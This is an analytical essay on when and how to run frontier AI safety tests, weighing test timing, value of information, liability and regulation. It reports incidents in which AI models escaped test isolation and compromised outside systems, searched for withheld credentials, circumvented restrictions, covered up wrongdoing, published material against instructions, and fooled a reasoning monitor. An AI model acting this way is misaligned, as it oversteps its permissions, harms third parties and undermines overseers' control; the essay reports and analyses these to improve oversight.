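The developer could instead space its tests by the loss itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using loss as a common scale for safety standards across companies. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A schedule based only on loss would have called for no new tests between them. A developer could avoid this by retesting whenever either the loss or the index score changes by a set amount.

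Forecasts can help evaluators decide how hard the next tests should be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale and extends the trend of the best models. But such trends can change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, so an evaluator relying on the earlier trend would have prepared tests for only about half of the progress that followed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that many of the observations behind such forecasts come from a few sources, so forecasts that agree may share the same error. Evaluators therefore have reason to spread the harder tests across difficulties well above what the central forecast implies.

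*CENTRY* (2026), a formal model of continuous risk monitoring, guarantees that if its assumptions hold and the average detection delay is at most D, the delay is at most D/δ with probability 1 − δ. An average delay of two months therefore gives 95% confidence of detection within 40 months. If detection happened at a constant rate, as in the simplest case of Bova and colleagues' theory, the same average would give 95% confidence within about six months. A developer planning its response needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and that depends on how well its tests cover the levels just above the threshold.

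## When to test: training, internal use, release and after

A test result can improve a decision only while that decision is still open. If a test meant to inform whether to publish a model's weights finishes the day after publication, its result is useless for that decision, however accurate it is. If the company instead serves the model online, the same late result can still be useful, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

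### What a late result is worth

The developer in the release example had a prior of 5%, and its test was worth 2.84. Suppose the test takes three months, the model will be in use for a year, and the losses fall evenly across that year. If the developer waits for the result before release, it gets the full 2.84, minus the cost of the delay. If it releases the model online without heavy safeguards and adds them if the test flags danger, the result affects only the last nine months and is worth 2.13. Waiting is worthwhile only if the three-month delay costs less than the difference, 0.71.

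Now suppose the developer plans to publish the weights, but would keep the model behind a protected online service if the test flagged it. After publication, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. A late result can't change that, so waiting for the test gains the full 2.84. With the same losses, the developer should accept a delay up to four times as costly as for the online model. The real difference is probably larger, because people can keep using their copies after the year ends.

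Withdrawing an online model stops further use, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened. If most of the expected harm comes from a single attack soon after release, a result that arrives three months later is worth much less than 2.13.

A developer can also begin with strict terms and loosen them later. With a prior of 20%, it would release the model with heavy safeguards and could remove them after a clean result three months later. While the slow test runs, some legitimate users would get unnecessary refusals, but nobody would be exposed to an unprotected model.

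### The order of the decisions

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors the model closely. During external deployment, it also has to protect against misuse by outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

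The table splits external deployment into three, because a developer decides separately about a limited release, a public release and any later changes.

| When | Decision still open | What the developer can undo | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Whether to continue, pause or change the training | Almost everything, unless the model has acted outside its environment | An unfinished snapshot |
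| Before internal use | Which staff and systems may use the model, and with what permissions | Access, but not leaks or damage to company systems | An early usable version |
| Before limited release | Which customers get the model, and on what terms | Customers' access, but not what they have already done with it | Close to final |
| Before public release | Whether to release, with which safeguards, and whether to publish the weights | Online access, but not publication of the weights | The final model with its safeguards |
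| After release | Whether to withdraw the model or change its safeguards | Future use of an online model | The model in use, until the developer updates it |

### During training

How early a developer needs a result depends on when it has promised to act. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at a High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at a Critical threshold needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. A test for a High threshold can therefore wait until training is over, but a test for a Critical threshold would then come too late to inform some decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

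Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic tests several of them and bases its final judgment on the candidates for release and on the trend over training. For Claude Mythos Preview's automated chemical and biological tests, it reported the highest score any snapshot achieved, so an ability shown by one snapshot counted even if another scored poorly.

Studies with human participants take too long to repeat for every snapshot of a model. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview's expert red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot, in a version without the usual safeguards. It then compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one had comparable dangerous abilities. This lets a slow trial start early, but the comparison can miss differences that the automated tests don't detect. If two snapshots both score near the maximum on a test,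 one could still be much better at helping a biologist plan an experiment. As a quick check, a few of the same experts could repeat part of the exercise with the final model.

Behavior can change more between snapshots than ability does. All of Mythos Preview's most severe misbehavior during internal use came from earlier versions. Anthropic adjusted the training in response, and the final version behaved much better. A bad behavioral result from a snapshot is therefore a good reason to change the training, but weaker evidence about the model that customers will get. A good result also needs to be checked again on the final version, since behavior may have changed.

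Training is usually easy to reverse because a developer can stop a run and go back to an earlier snapshot, but that doesn't undo any effects the model has had outside its training environment. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way to send questions from its training environment to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI now has a control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In a case like this, a faster cutoff would save little time unless people also decided faster. Under OpenAI's current rules, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which solves part of the problem.

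### Before internal use

Internal use gives a model access to things that outside customers never see, which at OpenAI include the company's source code, internal messages and computing infrastructure. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests target particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model would behave.

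Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so for any model. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

The review missed the most worrying behaviors, which appeared only after staff began using the model under monitoring. Early versions searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, and one published internal technical material against a user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. It said the review had missed these behaviors because automated testers struggle to imitate very long working sessions, the worst behaviors are rare, and a 24-hour limit encourages people to look for blatant failures. It added that restricting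 the model to a small group had reduced the variety of tasks it was given.

Most short reviews would miss some behaviors simply because they are so rare. When Anthropic monitored its coding tool, it found clear cover-ups of wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts. Even at one in a million, a reviewer would need to read about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A test can provoke a behavior more often than ordinary work does, but only if the testers already have some idea what to provoke.

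Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the software that staff use. Rehearsals should be especially useful because any time spent fixing a broken test comes out of the 24 hours.

### Before a limited or public release

A limited release lets a developer choose its customers as well as its safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. If a partner had misused the model, Anthropic could have cut off its access, but the partner would still have known about any security flaws it had already found.

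A model's good behavior during a limited release is weak evidence that it will behave well after a public one, because vetted partners have little reason to attack the safeguards. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty program continued to use its generally available models instead of Mythos Preview. Before a public release, the developer therefore needs separate tests in which people or automated systems try to get past the safeguards.

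OpenAI adds such tests at this point. According to 日本時事新聞, it uses an automated system to attack its most advanced models and brings in outside testers for the most capable. It also reviews warnings from monitoring during internal use to see whether the model's underlying behavior has changed. This review uses evidence the company has already collected, so it probably takes little effort compared with a new trial.

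Developers who publish a model's weights can't reverse that decision, so their last chance to test beforehand is just before release. They should test the weights without their safeguards and with further training of the kind an attacker might add. For an online model, testing the complete service, including the filters, is more important because that is what an attacker will face.

### After release

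A released model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if someone connects it to better tools. The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting memory flaws, described earlier, came from better supporting software. A pre-release test result can therefore go out of date while the model is still in use.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the period after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The second rule is more useful for decisions because it requires a new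 review when there is reason to expect a different result. The six-month check is meant to catch changes that nobody noticed.

OpenAI also investigates use after the fact. AI agents and human reviewers search for people misusing a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they can combine evidence from accounts that each look harmless alone. The findings inform decisions about banning users and improving filters, but the search can't cover traffic missing from the logs, as Anthropic's contractor chats were.

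### Frequent tests or thorough ones

Until October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment every three months. It then changed the requirement to one assessment for every six months of accumulated improvements after the main training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The company had found that under the three-month schedule its teams had to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

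A simple model shows when this is a good exchange. Suppose a developer tests every T months, a model crosses a threshold at a random time between two tests, and each test afterwards has an independent chance c of catching the crossing. The average time from crossing to detection is:

T/2 + T(1 − c)/c

The first term is the average wait for the next test, and the second is the extra wait caused by tests that miss. A quick test every three months with a 50% catch rate finds a problem after 4.5 months on average. A thorough test every six months with a 90% catch rate finds it after 3.7 months. The quick tests find it sooner only if their catch rate is above about 58%.

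The formula favours quick tests because it counts each repetition as a fresh chance of success, but repeating a test of the wrong skill adds no such chance. On the other hand, the formula counts only time, and a model can now improve much more in six months than one could in 2024.

Developers can run automated tests on every snapshot and run slow studies less often. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has a similar division. The company's full risk reports, due every three to six months, cover its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic allowed this gap so that it could write thorough reports without having to add very recent changes at short notice.

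Between reports, Anthropic must separately analyse any publicly released model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same for an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and publish that analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose such risks.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion, not when staff start using the model. An analysis published at the end of that period can help the company decide whether to continue internal use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start. The next risk report must then discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable. GovAI notes that the reports rely largely on self-reporting, and so does this deadline, because Anthropic decides whether a model is risky enough to trigger it.

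Outside review can also come late. When the policy calls for a full external review, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board finishes its own.

### When the study outlasts the model

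The Active Site trial, described at the start, was thorough but finished too late for the models it tested. Participants completed their laboratory work on August 22, 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* on February 18, 2026. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

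That range makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the models people were using by February. The laboratory trial Anthropic supported had the same problem.

A late study can still help with newer models if evaluators use it to choose faster tests. In the trial, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, one of the core tasks. An evaluator could check a new model for those errors in days. The trial's result would still be somewhat reassuring if the new model made the same errors, but evaluators would have a specific reason to stop relying on it if the model no longer did.

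Recording intermediate steps also makes a slow study useful sooner. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could not measure a modest difference in completion. But for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. A planned interim analysis of such steps could give a developer some evidence before the trial ended, although completing early steps is weaker evidence of danger than completing the whole workflow.

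### Harm caused by tests

Some tests put outsiders at risk. Anthropic has found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until a second search of its records in August or later.

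OpenAI had a similar incident in July, described in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached a real organisation during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

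The theorem that free information never has negative value doesn't apply to a test that can do damage. The expected harm must be subtracted from the test's value, along with money and delay. In the release example, suppose an escape during the test would cause a loss of 20 units. A 5% chance of an escape then subtracts 1 unit from the test's value of 2.84, and a chance above about 14% makes the test not worth running. If better isolation costs 0.3 units and cuts the chance from 5% to 0.5%, the total subtracted falls from 1 unit to 0.4. A developer that ignores harm to outsiders will underinvest in isolation, because outsiders may suffer most of the damage.

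This risk tends to be highest in the tests that reveal the most, because evaluators turn off safeguards and allow long runs to see everything a model can do. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had no cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests, and each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models this way.

Monitoring is another protection, but it needs testing too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviors seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitoring also adds to the computing load, by 20% at OpenAI during development, according to eWeek.

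### Testing earlier, or learning from use

Pre-release tests come too late for some of the most important decisions. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company published the model's system card. A test that finished during those weeks could inform the decision to release the model, but not the earlier decision to give it access to Anthropic's own systems.

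Some models never reach a release decision. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and one of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model. Evaluators who organise their work around launches would test such models late or not at all.

Running every test before internal use would waste effort. Tests for sabotage, hacking by the model itself and the automation of AI research should come before internal use, because those risks begin then. Tests of whether the public could misuse a model for biological weapons can usually wait for a version closer to release, as long as few people have access and the weights are secure. Testing the later version also gives more accurate results for the model the public would use.

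The opposite argument is that no set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release models gradually and learn from what happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model was much more persistent than earlier ones, and when a restriction blocked it, it often looked for a way round. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

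OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows all of the model's work in a session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers rated the missed ones as low in severity. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

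This is good evidence for monitored use by a small group, but weaker evidence for learning from a public release. OpenAI could see what the model was doing and stop it, but could not reverse everything it did. In one case, the model posted a new training method to a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to a public competition. That leak was harmless, but a leaked weapon design would be just as hard to recall.

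Learning from use works best when each failure does little damage and leaves a record, as when a coding agent exceeds its permissions on a monitored system. It is a poor way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because most attempts would leave few traces in the developer's records and the first clear evidence could be an outbreak.

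## Whose decisions a test result can change

The release example has so far included every loss, no matter who suffers it. A real developer bears only some of the harm its models cause, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. A test that is valuable to society can therefore be worthless to the company that decides whether to use the safeguards.

### A developer that bears a tenth of the harm

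Suppose the developer bears a tenth of any harm but the full cost of the safeguards. Its losses are then:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release with heavy safeguards | 8.2 | 8 |
| Release without them | 10 | 0 |

The expected loss is 8 + 0.2p with heavy safeguards and 10p without them. These are equal when 9.8p = 8, so the break-even prior is about 82%. It was 8.2% when the calculation included everyone's losses.

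At a prior of 5%, a flag from the original test raises the probability of danger to 29.6%. That is high enough to justify the safeguards for society but not for this developer. The developer would leave them off whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it. The test is worth 2.84 to society, but only if someone who counts all the losses, such as a regulator, can require the safeguards.

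No prior makes this test worth running for both the developer and society, because the ranges in which it can change their decisions don't overlap. The developer's break-even odds are 8 to 1.8. A flag multiplies the odds by 8 and a clean result multiplies them by 2/9, so the test can change the developer's decision only at priors between about 36% and 95%. For society, the range is 1.1% to 28.6%.

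What society gains from the test also depends on who makes the decision:

| Prior | Society's gain if a regulator decides | Society's gain if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.84 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 35.6 |

At a prior of 50%, the regulator would require the safeguards without any test. The developer would leave them off, and society's expected loss would be 50. With the test, the developer would add them to flagged models, and the expected loss would fall to 14.4. Requiring the safeguards would be better, with an expected loss of 9. But where nobody has the power to require them, a test that a regulator would consider redundant can prevent a lot of harm.

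Liability can make a test more useful by making the developer bear more of the harm. If its share is k, its break-even point is 8/(98k). At a prior of 5%, the developer would act on a flag if its share were above about 28%. A penalty for ignoring the flag could have the same effect. Ignoring it saves this developer about 5.1 units, so the developer would add the safeguards if it expected to pay more than that in fines.

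The one-tenth share is invented. The developer also probably wouldn't bear the full cost of the safeguards, since some of it falls on legitimate users the filters turn away. If the developer bore half the cost, its break-even point would be 41%, and with a prior of 5% it would still ignore a flag.

### Why tests have no single ranking

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that test A is worth at least as much as test B to every decision-maker, whatever their priors and losses, only if B is a degraded version of A. B counts as degraded if someone who had A's results, but didn't know the truth, could imitate B by adding random errors.

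The test described earlier that failed to draw out a model's ability is a degraded version of the original. An evaluator could match its results by running the original and using a coin toss to decide whether to ignore each flag. That would lower the catch rate from 80% to 40% and raise the clearance rate from 90% to 95%, so nobody has a reason to prefer the weaker test if both cost the same.

The test that was too easy caught 98% of dangerous models and cleared only 20% of safe ones. An evaluator could lower the original test's clearance rate for safe models to 20% by randomly turning clean results into flags, but the test would then catch only 95.6% of dangerous models. Because this adjustment can't match the easy test, some decision-makers should prefer the easy test.

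Suppose two decision-makers both have a prior of 20%. One uses the losses in the release example, and the other thinks a dangerous model would do twice as much harm, with or without safeguards.

| Test | Value with the original harm | Value with twice the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 0 |
| Too easy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fails to draw out the model's ability | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the harm lowers the break-even point to 4.1%. A clean result from the original test leaves a 5.3% chance of danger, so the second decision-maker would keep the safeguards on. A clean result from the easy test leaves a 2.4% chance, which is low enough to remove them.

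Blackwell's theorem does not rank most pairs of tests, so an evaluator who calls one test better than another usually has to say whose decision it is better for.

### What companies, customers and the public need

A developer can change the model or its safeguards, so it gains most from results that show what to fix. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), gives the example of feedback on specific attacks that get past a model's safeguards. A business customer usually can't change either, but it can decide whether to buy the model, which tasks to give it and how closely staff should check its work.

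Few evaluations answer a customer's questions. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the audience for evaluations is mostly developers and product teams, not the people and institutions closest to a model's use. An airline deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds, for example, needs to know how often the agent makes costly mistakes with the airline's own rules and customers. It has much less need to know whether the model could help a novice make a virus. Feedback buttons and incident logs provide some evidence from real use, but it arrives late and can miss people who have given up on the product.

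An insurer mainly decides what price to charge, and almost any test result can change that price a little. Suppose an insurer covers the developer's tenth of the harm. Without safeguards, its expected claim is 0.5 units before the test, 3.0 after a flag and 0.12 after a clean result. The test is therefore useful for setting the premium, even though the developer would ignore the result. But the premium wouldn't persuade the developer to add safeguards, because it reflects only the harm for which the developer is already liable. After a flag, the safeguards would cost 8 units and reduce the expected claim by only 2.9.

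Members of the public decide whether to use a product, how far to trust it and what to demand from politicians. They need results in plain language, from someone without a stake in the product. They also notice problems that no evaluator thought to test. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting and combining people's reports about AI systems, partly to reveal unintended effects on society. These reports can suggest what to test next, but they can't show how common a problem is unless someone also knows how many people used the system without trouble.

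### Regulators in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, even just for refusing a request for information.

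*Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for such models, can evaluate one to check whether a company is complying, if other information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

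A test result can lead directly to regulatory action. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

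A regulator that has to justify its decisions may need stronger evidence than a developer acting as a precaution. The AI Act doesn't translate "serious and substantiated" into a probability, but suppose a regulator can act only when the chance of danger is above 50%. At a prior of 5%, one flag doesn't raise the chance above 50%, so the original test alone is worth nothing. Flags from two independent tests raise it to 77%, and the pair is worth 2.8. For the decision-maker in the release example, who could act on the first flag, the second test added only 0.04. Regulators may therefore have good reason to repeat tests whose results a developer considers settled, though they must also consider the burden on the developer.

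Fines can also change what developers do with their own results. If one unit is $10 million, the developer that bears a tenth of the harm saves about $51 million by ignoring a flag. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of sales, or $300 million. If ignoring the flag broke the law, a 17% chance of that fine would be enough to change the company's decision.

The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and entered other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of December 6 and that formal investigations could open in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned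 whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said these incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such incidents, similar results from an unreleased model may be useful to its developer but give the Commission no grounds to act.

### Legislators in California and elsewhere

Legislators write rules that apply to many models over several years, so a verdict on one model is less useful to them than a trend across companies. They also need to know whether existing rules are working and what kinds of harm are becoming possible.

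Part of the purpose of California's SB-53 is to collect this evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB-53, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

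A law like this can be worthwhile for its value of information even before anyone knows what the next law should require, because its disclosures improve that later decision. How much they improve it depends on questions California has yet to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

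Vague frameworks would be particularly unhelpful. If a company says only that it will "take appropriate measures" after a worrying result, legislators can't tell whether the result changed anything. If the company names the result and the response in advance, legislators can check whether it did what it promised. Singer's report also says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. Without that capacity, the state would be trusting companies' unverified claims.

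Some legislators and public institutions need results well before a model is dangerous, because they take a long time to respond. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that testing AI agents on messy real-world tasks can give them this early warning, since new abilities appear before they spread through the economy. For example, evidence that AI can find serious software flaws could prompt operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI for defence. A demonstration that succeeds only occasionally, and with a lot of human help, might justify starting such work even if it is poor evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

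### Security agencies and the White House accord

A security agency can act without controlling a model's release. It can fix government computers, warn hospitals and power companies, or look for attackers already using similar tools. For these decisions, it needs to know which systems a model could break into and how soon others will have the same ability.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June, connects a test to several of these decisions. Under the order, agencies must create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners,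 and can work with the government to choose those partners.

By its explicit terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, so a bad result can't block a release under it. A bad result can still give defenders a head start. The head start is most useful if agencies decide beforehand who will get early access and which systems they will protect first, because 30 days is little time to start from nothing.

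Government evaluators also have access to information that companies lack. The AI Security Institute says that they can use their national security expertise to judge how a model might help an attacker. Working out in detail how harm could occur often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and groups.

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a separate, voluntary accord with President Trump on their companies' internal controls. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to have an independent auditor assess whether their controls work and a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into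 law over time.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration agreed on these deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
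| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline, so a board committee could meet in January with no audit to discuss. An audit that arrived later would help only if the committee met again. Companies could easily fix this by setting a date for the first audit and scheduling a committee meeting soon afterwards.

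According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls must monitor models' alignment in critical areas so that the models don't get into computer systems unexpectedly. A test of whether monitoring catches an escape would be directly useful to an audit of those controls. A trial of whether novices can make a virus would be much less obviously useful to the audit, though it could still be valuable to the company or another government.

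### Results as a public good

One test result can inform a developer, a regulator and thousands of customers, and none of them uses it up. Once the result is published, it is also hard to charge each of them for it. Markets tend to produce too little of goods with these two properties, which economists call public goods.

Suppose a test costs 1 unit and would improve five separate decisions by 0.4 units each. No single decision-maker would pay for it, although together they would gain 2 units. This is a reason for governments and charities to fund tests, or for companies to share the cost. (The gains can be added only if the decisions are separate. If a regulator requires safeguards on every model, a result that might have persuaded the developer to add them no longer has that value.)

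Blackwell's theorem also gives a reason to publish full scores. A pass or fail verdict is a degraded version of the score, because readers can work out the verdict from the score and the pass mark, but not the score from the verdict. A reader with different losses might have chosen a different pass mark. For any reader considered alone, the full score is at least as useful as the verdict.

But publication also informs attackers, and the theorem doesn't imply that giving everyone more information makes society better off. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological filter could do a lot of harm before the developer fixes the filter. For such results, evaluators can give the details to the developer and the relevant agency and publish only what others need for their own decisions.

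Information about how a government tests models is usually safer to publish than the tests themselves. In September 2026 a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework behind the June executive order and argued that the government should develop its review process transparently (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government could keep its hacking tasks secret and still say which risks it tests for, who sees the results and what follows from a designation. Companies and customers could then tell whether a federal review covered what they needed to know or whether they needed another test.

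### Choosing tests that policymakers would act on

In a May 2025 talk, *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, RAND fellow Kevin Wei recommended designing tests around policymakers' decisions. RAND's team asks whether demonstrating a capability would get policymakers to act, which requires that they care about the result and can do something about it. Evaluators might therefore test a capability that isn't the most worrying in isolation if it relates to something policymakers already care about and to an existing policy tool, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

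Testing a smaller risk can be the right choice if the result is more likely to improve a decision. A test with a 20% chance of improving a decision by 10 units has an expected value of 2 units, while one with a 1% chance of improving a decision by 100 units has an expected value of 1 unit.

Wei also recommends presenting results so that a busy official can understand them quickly. A score should come with an explanation of how the ability could cause harm, how large the risk is and what the official could do. He warns that small increases, none of which seems alarming, can add up to a large one. Evaluators can counter this by comparing each model with a fixed threshold as well as with the previous model. RAND also runs many benchmarks on many models to give policymakers an overview of the field instead of a comparison between a few systems.

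A drawback of serving policymakers as they are is that their present concerns determine what gets tested. In the United States, the June order covers hacking, and the accord's controls focus on models getting into computer systems. If evaluators pursued only these opportunities, they would move effort away from biology and manipulation and neglect domains that no decision-maker has claimed. The resulting lack of evidence could make those risks look less urgent.

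Independent evaluators are useful partly because they can resist this. The AI Security Institute lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" as a benefit of outside testing. It concentrates on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government has special expertise and other testers aren't already doing the same work. It says its tests help governments understand new risks, choose policies that make society more resilient, and revise those policies as models change. A government can't ask for a test of a risk it hasn't noticed, so an institute that only answered ministers' questions would be less useful to them.

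Choosing tests for their likely effect on policymakers can also distort the evidence. If evaluators run a test because a positive result would attract attention, they may be tempted to publish positive results and leave out the rest. Policymakers who suspect this will discount even the alarming results. The institute's practice of writing down its methods and the form of its expected claims before it receives a model makes such selection harder. Publishing those plans, and then every result that is safe to publish, would let others check whether results were left out.

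Even a well-chosen test may not persuade anyone if its result is uncertain. Anthropic originally hoped that evidence of a model reaching an important threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act as well. By February 2026 it had concluded that this had mostly failed. Its case was weak because it was unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds.

The difference in break-even points explains much of this. A 30% chance of danger was enough to justify safeguards in the release example, but it would not be enough for a developer with a break-even point of 82% or a regulator who needed at least 50%. A developer that wants others to act may need to gather stronger evidence than its own decision requires.

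Better evidence might not have been enough in Anthropic's case, because the company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety. A more accurate test can't change a government's decision if the government would refuse to act on any result, and evaluators can easily mistake that refusal for a demand for more evidence. Before starting an expensive study to persuade a government, evaluators should ask officials what result would change the decision. If nobody can name one, the money may be better spent on a test for a different decision-maker.

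Wei's advice can apply to some risks that no existing policy addresses, because he also suggests pointing policymakers towards promising new measures. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model can design dangerous genetic sequences could recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. Wei gives no evidence in his talk that tests designed this way change policy more often than others. His advice on presentation is still worth following for almost any test, because explaining a result clearly takes little effort compared with running the test. His rule for choosing which capabilities to test is better suited to part of a budget, with independent evaluators choosing their other tests by the size of the risk and the gaps in what others test.

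## What test results have changed in practice

Five decisions from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of whether AI companies act on test results. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether the company would have made the same decision without the result.

| Case | Result | Rule beforehand | Decision | Likely without the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold | Stronger safeguards unless a model is clearly below the threshold | Release with stronger safeguards | Yes |
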